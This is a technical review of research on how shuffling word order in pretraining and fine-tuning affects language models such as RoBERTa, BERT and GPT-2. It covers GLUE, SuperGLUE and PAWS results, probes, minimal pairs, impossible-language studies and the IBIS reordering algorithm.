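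The CoLA scores are too erratic to rank the models, although CoLA tests grammar and should be the most informative column. Each mean comes from five fine-tuning runs, and the standard deviations suggest that some runs failed completely. The 4-gram model's 35.25 ± 32.2 matches three runs at about 59 and two at zero, and the 3-gram model's figures fit one failure in five. If so, the successful runs of the 4-gram model did nearly as well as those of the normal model. The 1-gram model with varying seeds scored 50.14, against 31.08 for the original, further evidence that these differences are mostly noise.

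### Why the model without positions does so badly

The no-position model learned from normal text, yet it scores far below the 1-gram model on every task. On MNLI it does worse than the model with no pretraining. Sinha and colleagues conclude that position embeddings are critical for learning even when word order is not natural. This is correct, but the gap does not measure the value of word order, because position embeddings have other functions too.

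One function of position embeddings is to distinguish the hidden words from each other. In a window of 512 tokens, masked language modelling replaces about 60 with the same mask token. Without position embeddings, those 60 slots enter and leave the network as identical vectors, so the model has to make the same prediction for all of them. It can only predict which words are missing from the window as a whole. This fits the finding that the no-position model was the worst of the pretrained models at predicting hidden words in held-out text, behind even the frequency-only model.

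Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau (2022) directly tested the effect of the number of masked words in *Word Order Matters When You Increase Masking*. They trained small BERT models with and without position embeddings on an artificial language, whose grammar let them calculate the correct probability of every masked word. With one word masked, the two models did about equally well, because the remaining words nearly determined the answer whatever their order. The model without position embeddings fell further behind as more words were masked. The artificial language has a fixed word order, so the effect may be weaker in languages with freer order.

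Position embeddings also show which words are close together, and so probably belong to the same sentence. This matters in fine-tuning too. RoBERTa lacks the sentence embeddings that BERT uses to mark the two halves of a pair, so without positions the premise and hypothesis become a single bag of words. That probably explains its MNLI score, but not the seven-point gap to the 1-gram model on SST-2, which has only one sentence per example. The poor pretraining must therefore account for some of the damage.

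### What PAWS tests

Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) created *PAWS* (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling) because existing paraphrase datasets contain few pairs with the same words but different meanings, such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". BERT fine-tuned on Quora Question Pairs (QQP) reached 90.5% accuracy on QQP but only 33.5% on PAWS pairs made from Quora questions, because it classified nearly every pair with the same words as a paraphrase.

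To make such pairs, Zhang and colleagues labelled each word in a sentence with its part of speech or the type of name it was. They then rearranged the words, moving each only to a position with the same label, and used a language model to choose the most natural result. "Can a bad person become good?" became "Can a good person become bad?" Five people judged whether the sentences in each pair meant the same. In 88% of the swapped pairs from Wikipedia, they did not, so Zhang and colleagues added paraphrases by translating sentences into German and back. The Wikipedia part of PAWS, which Sinha and colleagues used, has 49,401 training pairs and 8,000 each for development and testing.

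In this part of the dataset, 44% of the pairs are paraphrases, so always answering "no" scores about 56%. A simple bag-of-words model scored 55.8% and BERT 90.4%. The no-position RoBERTa, at 57.22%, is hardly better than guessing, while the 1-gram model, at 89.69%, is about as good as ordinary BERT. The 1-gram model had never seen a sentence in its normal order before this training, yet it learned from fewer than 50,000 examples to tell who did what to whom, or at least to answer as if it could.

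The PAWS scores may be inflated. Yu and Ettinger (2021), in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Composition in Transformers*, found that how far a swapped word moves between the two sentences predicts the label, because words tend to move further in pairs that are not paraphrases. A linear classifier given only this distance, divided by sentence length, scored 71.34%, while five fine-tuned transformers scored between 80% and 91%. Fine-tuning on PAWS also hardly changed BERT's vectors or improved its handling of short phrases such as "law school" and "school law".

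This evidence is weaker than it seems. Yu and Ettinger used the Quora part of PAWS, where 69% of the pairs are not paraphrases, so the distance classifier is barely more accurate than always answering "not a paraphrase". None of these studies tested the cue on the Wikipedia part. A model also needs to know the positions of words to measure how far one has moved, so a model that relied on the cue could succeed without understanding the sentences but would still be using their word order.

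### Shuffling the fine-tuning examples as well

Sinha and colleagues also shuffled the fine-tuning examples to find out whether the tasks can be solved without word order or whether the 1-gram model learned word order during fine-tuning. They tested the resulting models on normal sentences and, in an appendix, on 100 shuffled versions of each test example.

The appendix lets us compare results as word order is added in steps. In the first column below, the 1-gram model gets shuffled text in pretraining, fine-tuning and testing. In the second, it still gets shuffled text in pretraining but normal text in fine-tuning and testing. The third column is for the model that gets normal text throughout.

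| Task | Shuffled throughout | Normal text from fine-tuning on | Normal text throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI | 88.21 | 89.05 | 92.45 |
| MNLI | 79.75 | 82.64 | 86.08 |
| MRPC | 82.65 | 85.97 | 89.09 |
| SST-2 | 86.25 | 90.41 | 93.75 |
| RTE | 64.88 | 68.48 | 73.62 |
| PAWS | 63.15 | 89.69 | 94.49 |

The model keeps most of its accuracy on the five GLUE tasks without word order at any stage, which agrees with what Hessel and Schofield found for normally pretrained encoders. On PAWS, fine-tuning on normally ordered text adds 26.5 points, so the model clearly learns about order from the labelled examples.

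The table also qualifies the paper's subtitle. On the GLUE tasks, word order in fine-tuning adds 0.8 to 4.2 points, and word order in pretraining adds another 3.1 to 5.1. Order therefore contributes little to the total score, but roughly half or more of that contribution comes from pretraining. Sinha and colleagues write that order does not matter in pretraining if the model can learn what it needs in fine-tuning, but on these tasks the model evidently did not learn all of it. The RTE figures are the least certain because they vary by several points between runs.

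The normal model was sometimes worse than the 1-gram model at learning from shuffled examples. When both were fine-tuned on shuffled sentences and tested on normal ones, the normal model scored 57.9 on RTE and 0.0 on CoLA, while the 1-gram model scored 65.7 and 24.5. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the normal model represents shuffled and normal sentences very differently, so what it learns from one kind does not carry over to the other.

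Unfamiliarity with scrambled text also explains part of the drop in accuracy when only the test sentences are shuffled. On MNLI, the normal model's accuracy fell from 86.1% to 68.1%, while the 1-gram model's fell from 82.6% to 76.7%. After fine-tuning on shuffled examples, both models reached about 80%. The normal model therefore lost roughly twelve points because it had not adapted to shuffled text, and about six because the text lacked word order.

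Sinha and colleagues also used a measure called description length to test how well the models learn from few fine-tuning examples. They split each dataset into nine blocks of growing size, from 64 examples to 10,000, and counted how many bits a model needed to encode the labels of examples it had not yet trained on. A model that learns faster needs fewer bits. The normal model needed the fewest on every task, by a wide margin on RTE, CoLA and PAWS. On PAWS its advantage was largest at the start and shrank with more training. Sinha and colleagues conclude that large fine-tuning datasets have hidden most of the effect of word order in pretraining.

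### Two kinds of evidence on syntax

Sinha and colleagues also tested how well the pretrained models capture grammar before fine-tuning, using trained probes and minimal-pair tests. The two methods gave sharply different results.

Their main probe does dependency parsing, or finding the word that each word depends on. In "the dog chased a small cat", "small" depends on "cat", and "cat" depends on "chased". The score is the percentage of words that the probe attaches correctly. The table gives results for the Penn Treebank, a collection of hand-parsed English, with a small neural network as the probe. The other columns show average accuracy on minimal pairs, where guessing gets 50%.

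| Pretraining | Parsing probe | Subject–verb agreement, Wikipedia | Constructed minimal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal text | 86.99 | 91.17 | 88.05 |
| 4-grams shuffled | 85.62 | 66.93 | 70.66 |
| 3-grams shuffled | 85.89 | 64.60 | 73.82 |
| 2-grams shuffled | 84.72 | 61.27 | 73.95 |
| 1-grams shuffled | 79.43 | 58.96 | 70.69 |
| Frequency only | 80.07 | 65.36 | 50.10 |

The probe's scores are nearly the same for the normal model and the 2-, 3- and 4-gram models. Its score for the 1-gram model is 7.6 points lower, which is still high for a model that has never seen normal syntax. This score is not evidence of syntactic knowledge, because the probe parsed slightly better with vectors from the frequency-only model. That model was pretrained on random strings of words, which cannot have taught it how English sentences fit together. The probe was trained on 39,832 parsed sentences and probably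 learned most of what it needed for parsing from them.

A stronger parser, which adds its own recurrent networks on top of the encoder, removed the differences. With it, the normal model reached 95.42%, the 1-gram model 95.90% and the frequency-only model 95.81%. Because of the added networks, these scores provide almost no evidence about the encoder itself.

Sinha and colleagues also ran ten probes from the SentEval toolkit, and the normal model scored highest on only three. Probes identified which words a sentence contained much more accurately from the 1-gram model (64.0% against 31.8%), and identified the tense of the main verb equally well from both. But probes on the normal model were much better at detecting whether two neighbouring words had been swapped (81.8% against 58.4%, where chance is 50%). A trained probe can therefore reveal the loss of word order if its task depends on it.

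The models differ much more clearly on the minimal-pair tests. Linzen and colleagues' Wikipedia sentences have at least one noun between the subject and its verb, as in "the game that the guard hates is bad". The normal model chose the correct verb form 91% of the time and the 1-gram model 59%. In sentences with one intervening noun, the normal model gave the correct form a probability about 25 percentage points higher than the wrong one, while the difference for the 1-gram model was less than a tenth of a point.

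Such small differences make the weaker models' accuracy unreliable. Most of the original Wikipedia items need a singular verb, so a model that prefers singular verbs does well. In sentences with four intervening nouns, the frequency-only model scored 80%, which is the share of singular items. Sinha and colleagues corrected for this by repeating items until singular and plural were equally common, but the frequency-only model still scored 76%. A third set of sentences, in which random words replace the content words, did not separate the models. The normal model scored 68.7% and the 1-gram model 68.1%, with standard deviations of more than eleven points.

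The minimal-pair tests put the shuffled models at somewhat of a disadvantage, because models trained on scrambled text are poor at predicting words in normal sentences. A 1-gram model has no basis for predicting a verb rather than any other word in the gap in "the game that the guard hates ___ bad". But this is part of lacking knowledge of English syntax. The comparison suggests that probing results like those of Tenney and colleagues need a control, such as the frequency-only model, before anyone can attribute the score to pretraining.

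### How far the co-occurrence explanation goes

Sinha and colleagues conclude that "purely distributional information largely explains the success of pretraining". By distributional information they mean higher-order statistics about which words occur together. The idea goes back to the linguist Zellig Harris's distributional hypothesis that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts.

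The controls are the best evidence for this. On the seven accuracy tasks, the frequency-only model averages 18.6 points below the normal model, the window-shuffled model 9.9 points below and the 1-gram model 3.3 points below. Pretraining therefore helps little unless the text shows which words occur together, and it helps most when the text shows which words share a sentence. *On the Inductive Bias of Masked Language Modeling* (2021) gives a related explanation of why this kind of training works. Most randomly hidden words do not make useful quiz questions like "the capital of France is ___", so the paper instead compares masked language modelling to a statistical method that predicts each variable from all the others to find direct dependencies between them.

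The experiment shows that co-occurrence is enough to reach most of the score, but it doesn't show that ordinary RoBERTa gets its score that way. The minimal pairs show that the normal model has learned subject-verb agreement, and it may well use this knowledge on tasks that another model can solve without it. We also can't assume that the 1-gram model learned from co-occurrence alone, because Ravishankar and colleagues found that the shuffled models still carry information about word order. They also found that the gap to the normal model widens to 8.1 points on tasks that depend more on context.

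Chiang and Yogatama (2023) directly tested one version of the explanation in *The Distributional Hypothesis Does Not Fully Explain the Benefits of Masked Language Model Pretraining*. They invented a language in which every meaning has two synonyms, a and b, and two sets of rules for which meanings follow which. In one pretraining corpus, both synonyms appeared under both sets of rules, so a model could learn from their shared contexts that they were equivalent. In the other, the a-words appeared only under the first set and the b-words only under the second, which hid the equivalence.

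They then fine-tuned both models on a task that depended only on the words' meanings. When half the examples used a-words and half used b-words, the model that could have learned the synonyms needed fewer examples, since what it learned from one half applied to the other. It could also transfer from a-words to b-words, but less well as it saw more fine-tuning examples with only a-words. When the words stayed the same and the rules for combining them changed, both pretrained models beat one trained from scratch and knowing the synonyms made no difference, so some of the benefit of pretraining must come from something other than the synonyms.

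Chiang and Yogatama found that the words real BERT models treated as equivalent after pretraining were not the ones they treated as equivalent after fine-tuning on SST-2 and MNLI. This limits the co-occurrence explanation but doesn't refute it, because they tested only knowledge of synonyms, while the statistics Sinha and colleagues have in mind also include topics and typical combinations such as dogs and biting.

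Later work with other models has given mixed results. *Word Order and World Knowledge* (2024) tested the normal and shuffled models on word analogies and found that shuffling changed the scores only slightly and sometimes raised them, while removing position embeddings lowered them substantially. Shuffling text across the whole corpus also made little difference, even though it leaves no useful co-occurrence information, so the analogy test is probably a poor measure of what models learn in pretraining.

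*Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025) found that left-to-right models learned natural language more efficiently if they first trained on an artificial language of nested brackets. Text that copied only that language's frequencies of single symbols, pairs or triples helped less, and copying only single-symbol frequencies helped least. This suggests that structure beyond short-range statistics can be useful to a model, at least as preparation for pretraining.

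*Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* found that large language models tolerate shuffled reasoning chains. This tolerance also seems to come from pretraining, in this case on normal text. A 32-billion-parameter model with no instruction training extracted about 78% of the answers from shuffled chains, about as many as its instruction-trained version.

Sinha and colleagues leave open whether the result would be the same in languages with freer word order or richer word endings than English. Pretraining a model for each language on fully shuffled and normal text would give only two points of comparison per language. *Vocabulary shapes cross-lingual variation of word-order learnability in language models* (2026) instead varies the amount of shuffling continuously across translations of the same texts. It draws each new order $\pi$ from the Mallows model,

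$$P(\pi) = \frac{e^{-\theta\, d(\pi, \pi_0)}}{Z}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original order, $d$ is the distance between the two orders and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. At $\theta = 0$ every order is equally likely, and large positive values keep the sentence nearly intact. At $\theta = 1$, "the robot paints the cat" might become "robot the paints cat the". Negative values favour the reverse of the original sentence, which is just as regular as normal order but unlike the English that such a model would otherwise learn from. This makes it possible to separate the effect of losing a regular order from that of losing the familiar one, which the shuffled RoBERTa models cannot do.

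## What shuffled pretraining leaves intact

The 1-gram model that Sinha and colleagues pretrained on shuffled sentences lost only 3.3 points on the accuracy tasks. Word order may add little to pretraining, or the shuffled text may still have contained some order. Ravishankar and colleagues examined the same models and found that some information about order does remain after shuffling. They also found tasks on which the shuffled models do much worse than their GLUE scores suggest.

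### Reading positions from frozen vectors

They ran normal English sentences of at most 30 tokens through each frozen model and took the final vectors of two words. A logistic regression then predicted which word came first. In a separate test, a linear regression predicted a word's position in the sentence. Its training and test words did not overlap, so it could not rely on having learned that "the" often comes early. R² is the share of the variation in position that this regression explains.

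| Frozen model | Which word came first, 2,000 training examples | 5,000 | 10,000 | Position, R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 81.5% | 81.7% | 80.4% | 0.68 |
| 1-grams shuffled | 66.0% | 65.0% | 71.8% | 0.60 |
| No position embeddings | 50.4% | 53.4% | 50.2% | 0.03 |

With 2,000 training examples, the 1-gram model scores about halfway between guessing and the normal model, and with 10,000 it scores closer to the normal model. 2,000 examples are probably too few for this classifier, which takes two vectors of 768 numbers each as input.

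Ravishankar and colleagues conclude that shuffled models contain substantial information about the original word order, which is true in a limited sense. The test sentences were in normal order, and residual connections can carry a token's position embedding to the top of the network whether or not the model has learned anything about English. The probe therefore shows that the 1-gram model encodes each token's position, but not that it has learned where English puts subjects and objects. A model with random weights and random position embeddings would have been a useful control, as would the frequency-only model, but the paper reports neither for this test.

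### How order survives the shuffle

More surprisingly, the 1-gram model's position embeddings are similar for nearby positions, and the similarity depends mostly on the distance between two positions, wherever they are in the text. The model has apparently learned something about distance, which it could not have done if neighbouring tokens in its training text were unrelated.

The main reason is that Sinha and colleagues shuffled the words before the tokenizer cut them into pieces. Take "the unhappy dog barked", and suppose that the tokenizer splits "unhappy" into "un" and "happy". The two ways of shuffling might produce these token sequences:

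- Shuffling words, then splitting: dog, the, barked, un, happy
- Splitting, then shuffling tokens: happy, barked, un, the, dog

When whole words are shuffled, "happy" still follows "un" in "unhappy". A model predicts a hidden "happy" better if it attends to the previous token, and position embeddings allow an attention head to learn this. The same head is then useful on normal text, where the previous token is often a related word, such as the adjective before a noun.

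To test this, Ravishankar and colleagues trained small versions of RoBERTa on 100,000 sentences from books, with one attention head per layer and vectors a twelfth of the usual size. The position embeddings of the model trained on shuffled words showed the same banded pattern of similarities as those of the full-size models. The model trained on shuffled tokens lacked this pattern, though its position embeddings still had some structure. The attention weights also fit this account, since tokens in the full-size 1-gram model tend to attend most strongly to their neighbours, even in the lowest layer, while the no-position model has no such preference.

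Current models also handle shuffled words much better than shuffled tokens. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, models could still extract most answers from a chain of reasoning after its words were shuffled. When its tokens were shuffled instead, accuracy fell to 1.3% for OLMo-3.1-32B and 3.3% for GPT-OSS-120B, about what they scored without the chain.

Some neighbours also stay together by chance. In a random arrangement of $n$ words, the probability that a given word still comes directly before its original successor is

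$$\frac{(n-1)!}{n!} = \frac{1}{n}$$

because the pair can be treated as a single unit. Each original pair therefore survives about one time in five in a five-word sentence, but only one time in 25 in a sentence of 25 words. (The rule that no word may keep its place raises the figure slightly in short sentences.) Shuffling tokens does not prevent this, although Ravishankar and colleagues found fewer surviving pairs than when they shuffled words.

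The remaining structure probably comes from a link between sentence length and vocabulary. For example, "thank" often occurs in very short sentences, while other words are typical of long ones. The 25th token must come from a sentence of at least 25 tokens, so words typical of long sentences are more likely in that position. Ravishankar and colleagues tested this with two corpora of randomly drawn tokens. In one, the tokens were unrelated to sentence length, and the position embeddings showed no pattern. In the other, they drew 80% of the tokens in short sentences from one half of the vocabulary and 80% of those in long sentences from the other half, and the position embeddings did show a pattern.

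This shows that a link between sentence length and word choice can give structure to position embeddings, but the link in their corpus is far stronger than any in real English. The link also gives no information about word order within a sentence, so a model could not use it to learn that adjectives precede nouns.

Two of these leaks, the intact words and the surviving pairs, mostly preserve local order. Results from a probe for grammatical dependencies fit this. The 1-gram model came closest to the normal model when the two linked words were adjacent, and the no-position model fell further behind the normal model as the distance between them grew.

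Ravishankar and colleagues also tested whether the no-position model could learn to use positions during fine-tuning. They added random position embeddings to it just before fine-tuning it on five GLUE tasks. Scores improved only on MNLI, where adding random noise also gave a slight gain. Fixed embeddings that already encode distance did not help. A model therefore seems to learn how to use position embeddings in pretraining, and shuffled text is enough for that. This may be why the 1-gram model did so well on PAWS, since it could already track positions and only had to learn what English word order means.

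The leaks' contribution to the GLUE scores is still uncertain. Ravishankar and colleagues used small models that were too weak to fine-tune, so they did not measure how a full-size model pretrained on shuffled tokens would score.

### Tasks beyond GLUE

SuperGLUE is a harder successor to GLUE, and WinoGrande is a collection of pronoun-style puzzles from which its developers filtered out examples with easy cues. The table shows scores for Sinha and colleagues' pretrained models after normal fine-tuning. The last column, calculated from the others, shows how much of the normal model's lead over the frequency-only model the 1-gram model keeps.

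| Task | What the model has to decide | Normal | 1-grams shuffled | No positions | Frequency only | Lead kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | which of two causes or effects is more plausible | 61.6 | 59.7 | 55.6 | 56.1 | 65% |
| MultiRC (F1) | which of several answers about a text are right | 67.8 | 66.2 | 52.8 | 52.6 | 89% |
| MultiRC (all answers right) | the same | 21.9 | 15.0 | 3.8 | 6.4 | 55% |
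| BoolQ | the answer to a yes/no question about a text | 77.6 | 72.4 | 66.0 | 66.7 | 52% |
| CommitmentBank (F1) | whether a text implies an embedded clause | 88.2 | 79.7 | 63.5 | 65.6 | 62% |
| ReCoRD (F1) | which name is missing from a statement about a news story | 73.5 | 61.1 | 23.8 | 31.0 | 71% |
| WiC | whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | 67.4 | 63.0 | 55.4 | 57.3 | 56% |
| WSC | what a pronoun refers to | 73.5 | 62.9 | 63.09 | 65.14 | none |
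| WinoGrande | which of two names fits a sentence | 62.9 | 55.7 | 52.73 | 51.68 | 36% |

Ravishankar and colleagues divide the tasks into two groups. On COPA and MultiRC, the 1-gram model scores only 1.75 points below the normal model on average, a gap similar to that on GLUE. On the other six tasks it is 8.1 points behind, which they attribute to the greater role of context. In the pronoun puzzle "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", either man could just as plausibly have explained his theory to the other. To work out who "he" is, a model has to identify who did the explaining, which in English depends on word order.

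The division is less clear than the averages suggest. MultiRC belongs in the first group only when scored by F1, which gives partial credit. The 1-gram model gets every answer right on 15.0% of questions, compared with 21.9% for the normal model, a loss of almost a third. The gap on COPA is small partly because pretraining helps little there. The 1-gram model keeps about the same share of the normal model's lead on COPA as on CommitmentBank or ReCoRD.

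On WSC, the 1-gram model scores 62.9, no better than the no-position model's 63.09, and the frequency-only model does slightly better than both. Shuffled pretraining gave no measurable benefit on WSC, so the 1-gram model's score there cannot show what survives the shuffle. The normal model's 73.5 suggests that something in ordered text helps with these pronouns. WinoGrande provides somewhat better evidence, since the 1-gram model scores 55.7 there, a few points above both controls and above the 50% expected from guessing.

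Preserving longer phrases helps more on some tasks than others. The 4-gram model, whose training text preserved runs of four words, nearly matches the normal model on CommitmentBank (87.9 against 88.2). On ReCoRD it scores 64.6, 8.9 points below the normal model, so order over longer distances probably matters there. ReCoRD and WinoGrande were both filtered to exclude examples that models could solve by simple cues, and Ravishankar and colleagues suggest that this filtering forces models to use word order.

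### Positions matter more when more words are missing

Shuffled pretraining text still has position embeddings attached, and how useful they are depends on how hard the pretraining task is. Lasri and colleagues compared small BERT models with the best possible predictions and found that the models needed position embeddings only when several words were hidden.

For each hidden word in their artificial language, they calculated one ideal distribution for a reader who sees the order of the remaining words ($p_o$) and another for a reader who sees only which words remain ($p_u$). They then measured how far a model's predictions $q$ were from each ideal, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

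$$D(p, q) = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the visible context and $y$ a possible hidden word. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical.

With one hidden word, $p_o$ and $p_u$ were nearly the same. An English example shows why. If "bit" is missing from "the dog bit the man", the remaining words make it clear in any order that a verb is missing. If "dog" and "the" are missing too, a reader needs to know which gap is which. As the number of hidden words grew, $p_o$ and $p_u$ moved apart. BERT with position embeddings stayed close to $p_o$ throughout, while BERT without them stayed close to $p_u$. The model without position embeddings learned roughly what can be predicted from a bag of words, and did not use word co-occurrence to reconstruct the order.

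Lasri and colleagues therefore warn about comparing masked language models with models that predict the next word. The latter do well without position embeddings, but part of their apparent advantage may come from an easier task, since they predict only one word at a time.

### Shuffled text for models that predict the next word

In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 small, a next-word model, from scratch on "impossible languages", altered versions of English that no human community could plausibly speak. They were responding to a claim by Noam Chomsky and other linguists that language models learn possible and impossible languages equally easily.

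The training text was BabyLM, a corpus meant to match the amount of language a child encounters. Kallini and colleagues shuffled tokens rather than words, so the pieces of a word were not kept together. They measured learning by perplexity on new sentences altered in the same way. A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

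Perplexity was highest when each sentence was shuffled into a new random order, and second highest when all sentences of the same length were rearranged in the same way. Shuffling only within windows of ten, five or three tokens raised perplexity less, and smaller windows gave lower perplexity. Reversing sentences had little effect, but unaltered English still had the lowest perplexity. Results from models without position embeddings supported the same conclusions. Kallini and colleagues think the cause is information locality, meaning that words that help predict each other tend to be close together, which suits a model that predicts each token from the ones before it.

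Random shuffling would raise perplexity even for a perfect learner. Ten different tokens can come in about 3.6 million orders, so choosing one at random adds up to 21.8 bits of unpredictability, or 2.2 bits per token, which can multiply perplexity by up to 4.5. The actual increase is smaller because English word order is already partly unpredictable. The fixed shuffles are a fairer test, because they can be undone and add almost no randomness. A left-to-right model is still at a disadvantage, because the rearrangement depends on the length of the sentence, which is not given in advance.

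Kallini and colleagues probed the models for sentence structure and found minimal differences, although the models' perplexities differed clearly. As with the shuffled RoBERTa models, a trained probe was a poor way to detect what the models had lost by training on altered text.

### Larger models and more languages

*Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the difficulty disappears in larger models. The table shows how much higher perplexity was on shuffled BabyLM text than on the unshuffled version. The even-odd shuffle puts all the even-numbered tokens first, then the odd-numbered ones.

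| Model | Even-odd shuffle | Fixed shuffle | Random shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | +30.3% | +58.3% | +83.9% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | +15.0% | +36.6% | +91.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | +13.3% | +21.8% | +33.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion weights | +10.1% | +17.0% | +39.3% |

The gap for the reversible shuffles is smaller in the larger models, while the gap for the random shuffle grows with model size within each family. Jia and colleagues conclude that large models rely less on grammar and more on meaning. That goes too far, because the Llama and Qwen models had already been pretrained on trillions of tokens of ordinary text and were only fine-tuned on shuffled text, so they could draw on a detailed knowledge of English while learning the rearrangement. The experiment is closer to fine-tuning BERT on shuffled sentences than to pretraining RoBERTa on them, and it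 doesn't show that a large model could learn a shuffled language from scratch.

Tests in other languages have given conflicting results. In *Anything Goes?*, Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 small on translations of the same texts in twelve languages, and on reversibly altered versions of each. In every language except Italian, the natural version had lower perplexity than all its altered versions at every checkpoint. In Italian, swapping neighbouring tokens made no significant difference. But perplexity did not separate natural languages as a group from altered ones, since Russian, Turkish and Arabic were all harder for the model than English shuffled in windows of three tokens.

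Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, found that GPT-2 had no general preference for natural languages. Across nine languages and six alterations, it learned the natural version more easily in 28 of 54 comparisons, about what chance would give. This total combines very different alterations. Swapping neighbouring words made learning harder in eight of the nine languages, but swapping just the first and third words of a sentence did so in only two, which is hardly surprising for such a small change. The count also ignores the size of the differences, and many of the learning curves nearly coincide.

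Some of the disagreement may come from what each team shuffled. Ziv and colleagues split text only at spaces, so they moved whole words. Kallini and colleagues and Yang and colleagues moved tokens, which breaks up words as well as sentences. *Vocabulary shapes cross-lingual variation of word-order learnability in language models* compared word and token shuffling in ten European languages, varying the degree of shuffling continuously. Shuffling tokens raised the model's surprisal (the logarithm of perplexity) more than shuffling words, especially in languages such as Finnish and Czech, where words tend to split into more pieces. But shuffling whole words also made every language harder to learn, so the difference in what was shuffled cannot be the only reason Ziv and colleagues found so little effect.

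In the same study, languages with free word order, such as Czech, did not as a group suffer less from shuffling than English or French (p = 0.55), contrary to a common expectation. Reversing the sentences had hardly any effect in either group. Simple text statistics predicted the effect of shuffling better, including the share of a text covered by its 100 most common words, average sentence length and the number of different word forms. A statistical model using these statistics predicted the surprisal of a language left out of its training data with an R² of 0.97. That figure is inflated because the curves for all ten languages have a similar shape, peaking where the order is completely random. At a fixed degree of shuffling, the average R² was 0.79, which is still good but rests on only ten languages.

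Less drastic changes to word order reveal weaker preferences. In *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?*, Xu, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025) changed word order to break patterns that most human languages follow. The models often learned the altered versions more slowly but ended up about as good on some measures. In *Left-Branching Transformers Excel at Right-Branching Languages*, Arzt, Hanbury and Blevins (2026) found that word-order preferences depend on the training data. On 192 artificial languages, GPT-2-style models did best when modifiers came before the words they modify. On natural languages, models with 1,000 MB of training text did best on languages with English's subject–verb–object order, which Arzt and colleagues attribute to the quality of the available text.

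Models can also learn an order they have never directly seen. Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences*, removed every noun phrase with more than one modifier from a Wikipedia corpus of 100 million tokens, leaving phrases such as "two dogs" and "fluffy dogs". Models trained on the rest still preferred the normal order, as in "two fluffy dogs", in 70% to 76% of test pairs. The strength of association between each kind of modifier and its noun did not explain the preference. This result is a reason for caution about any corpus that is supposed to contain no order.

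Linguists disagree about whether these models resemble human learners. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) argues that success on even some impossible languages counts against the resemblance, however hard such languages are on average. A more direct test of what shuffled pretraining preserves is whether a model trained on shuffled text can restore normal order. In *Language Re-generation*, Mohammadi, Frank and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models that Kallini and colleagues had trained on altered English, using 100,000 pairs of altered and normal sentences.

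After full shuffling, the model restored about 23% of short sentences (12 words on average) exactly, but only 1% of long ones (47 words on average), though its output for the long ones was fluent English with roughly natural distances between related words. The model for text shuffled within three-token windows exactly restored 17% of the short sentences and 25% of the long ones, probably because longer sentences provide more context while each token stays close to its original place.

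## How much of the order can be recovered from the words alone

The shuffling results are less surprising if readers can usually infer a sentence's order from its words alone, as they can with "chewed", "dog" and "bone". Word order would then add little information to most sentences, and a model could do without it and still capture most of the meaning, whatever it has learned about syntax.

Mahowald, Diachek and colleagues (2022), in *Experimentally measuring the redundancy of grammatical cues in transitive clauses*, measured how often people can tell the subject from the object using the words alone. They took the subject, verb and object from real sentences, removed any endings that showed their roles, and asked people which noun did the action. English speakers chose correctly 88% to 90% of the time in four runs, and Russian speakers 87% of the time. A small neural classifier that saw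 only word vectors did about as well, with a median accuracy of 87% across corpora in 30 languages, though in some languages the words still had their case endings.

Mahowald and colleagues conclude that grammatical cues are necessary in at most 10% to 15% of such sentences. That is probably too low, because people who guess between two nouns are right half the time. If people knew the answer for a share $x$ of the sentences and guessed on the rest, then $x + (1-x)/2 = 0.89$, which makes $x$ about 0.78, so they needed a cue in roughly one sentence in five. But the experiment left out clauses with pronouns, about 85% of the English sample, and pronouns such as "he" and "them" often reveal their role. With pronouns included, the paper estimates that word order is redundant in about 95% of English clauses. Correcting for guesses lowers this to about 90%.

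### Reordering a bag of words with GPT-2

A whole sentence is harder to put back in order than three words, because 20 different words have more than 10¹⁸ possible orders. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* introduced IBIS (inference by iterative shuffling), an algorithm that searches for the order with the highest probability under GPT-2.

IBIS starts from a random order and improves it by cutting the sentence into pieces and rearranging them. If the current order is "chased the cat the hungry mouse", swapping the two halves gives "the hungry mouse chased the cat". There are far too many possible rearrangements to score them all with GPT-2, so IBIS first estimates which ones look promising. For every pair of words in the current order, it computes the cost of placing word $j$ straight after word $i$:

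$$c(i \to j) = -\log p(w_j \mid w_0 w_1 \dots w_i)$$

Adding up these scores gives only a quick estimate for any rearrangement, because moving a piece also changes the context of the words after it. IBIS then uses GPT-2 to fully score 128 of the most promising candidates and keeps the best one if it improves on the current order. It stops after 128 steps without improvement.

On *Wall Street Journal* sentences, the orders the search found were on average slightly more probable under GPT-2 than the originals. So the search works, and its remaining errors come mostly from the probabilities GPT-2 assigns to sentences.

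The researchers next fine-tuned BERT-base on normal GLUE text and tested it on normal sentences, randomly shuffled sentences, and shuffled sentences that IBIS had put back into a likely order. In the pair tasks, IBIS ordered each sentence separately. The scores are means over 32 random seeds. The last column, calculated from the others, shows how much IBIS recovered of the score lost to shuffling.

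| Task | Normal | Shuffled | Reordered by IBIS | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.7 | 65.5 | 79.4 | 76% |
| QNLI | 90.7 | 74.8 | 86.4 | 73% |
| RTE | 64.8 | 56.5 | 64.8 | 100% |
| QQP | 90.6 | 74.2 | 88.9 | 90% |
| MRPC | 83.6 | 73.1 | 81.0 | 75% |
| STS-B (Pearson correlation) | 88.3 | 82.1 | 87.8 | 92% |
| SST-2 | 91.9 | 80.7 | 86.0 | 47% |
| CoLA (Matthews correlation) | 58.2 | 0.4 | 39.2 | 67% |

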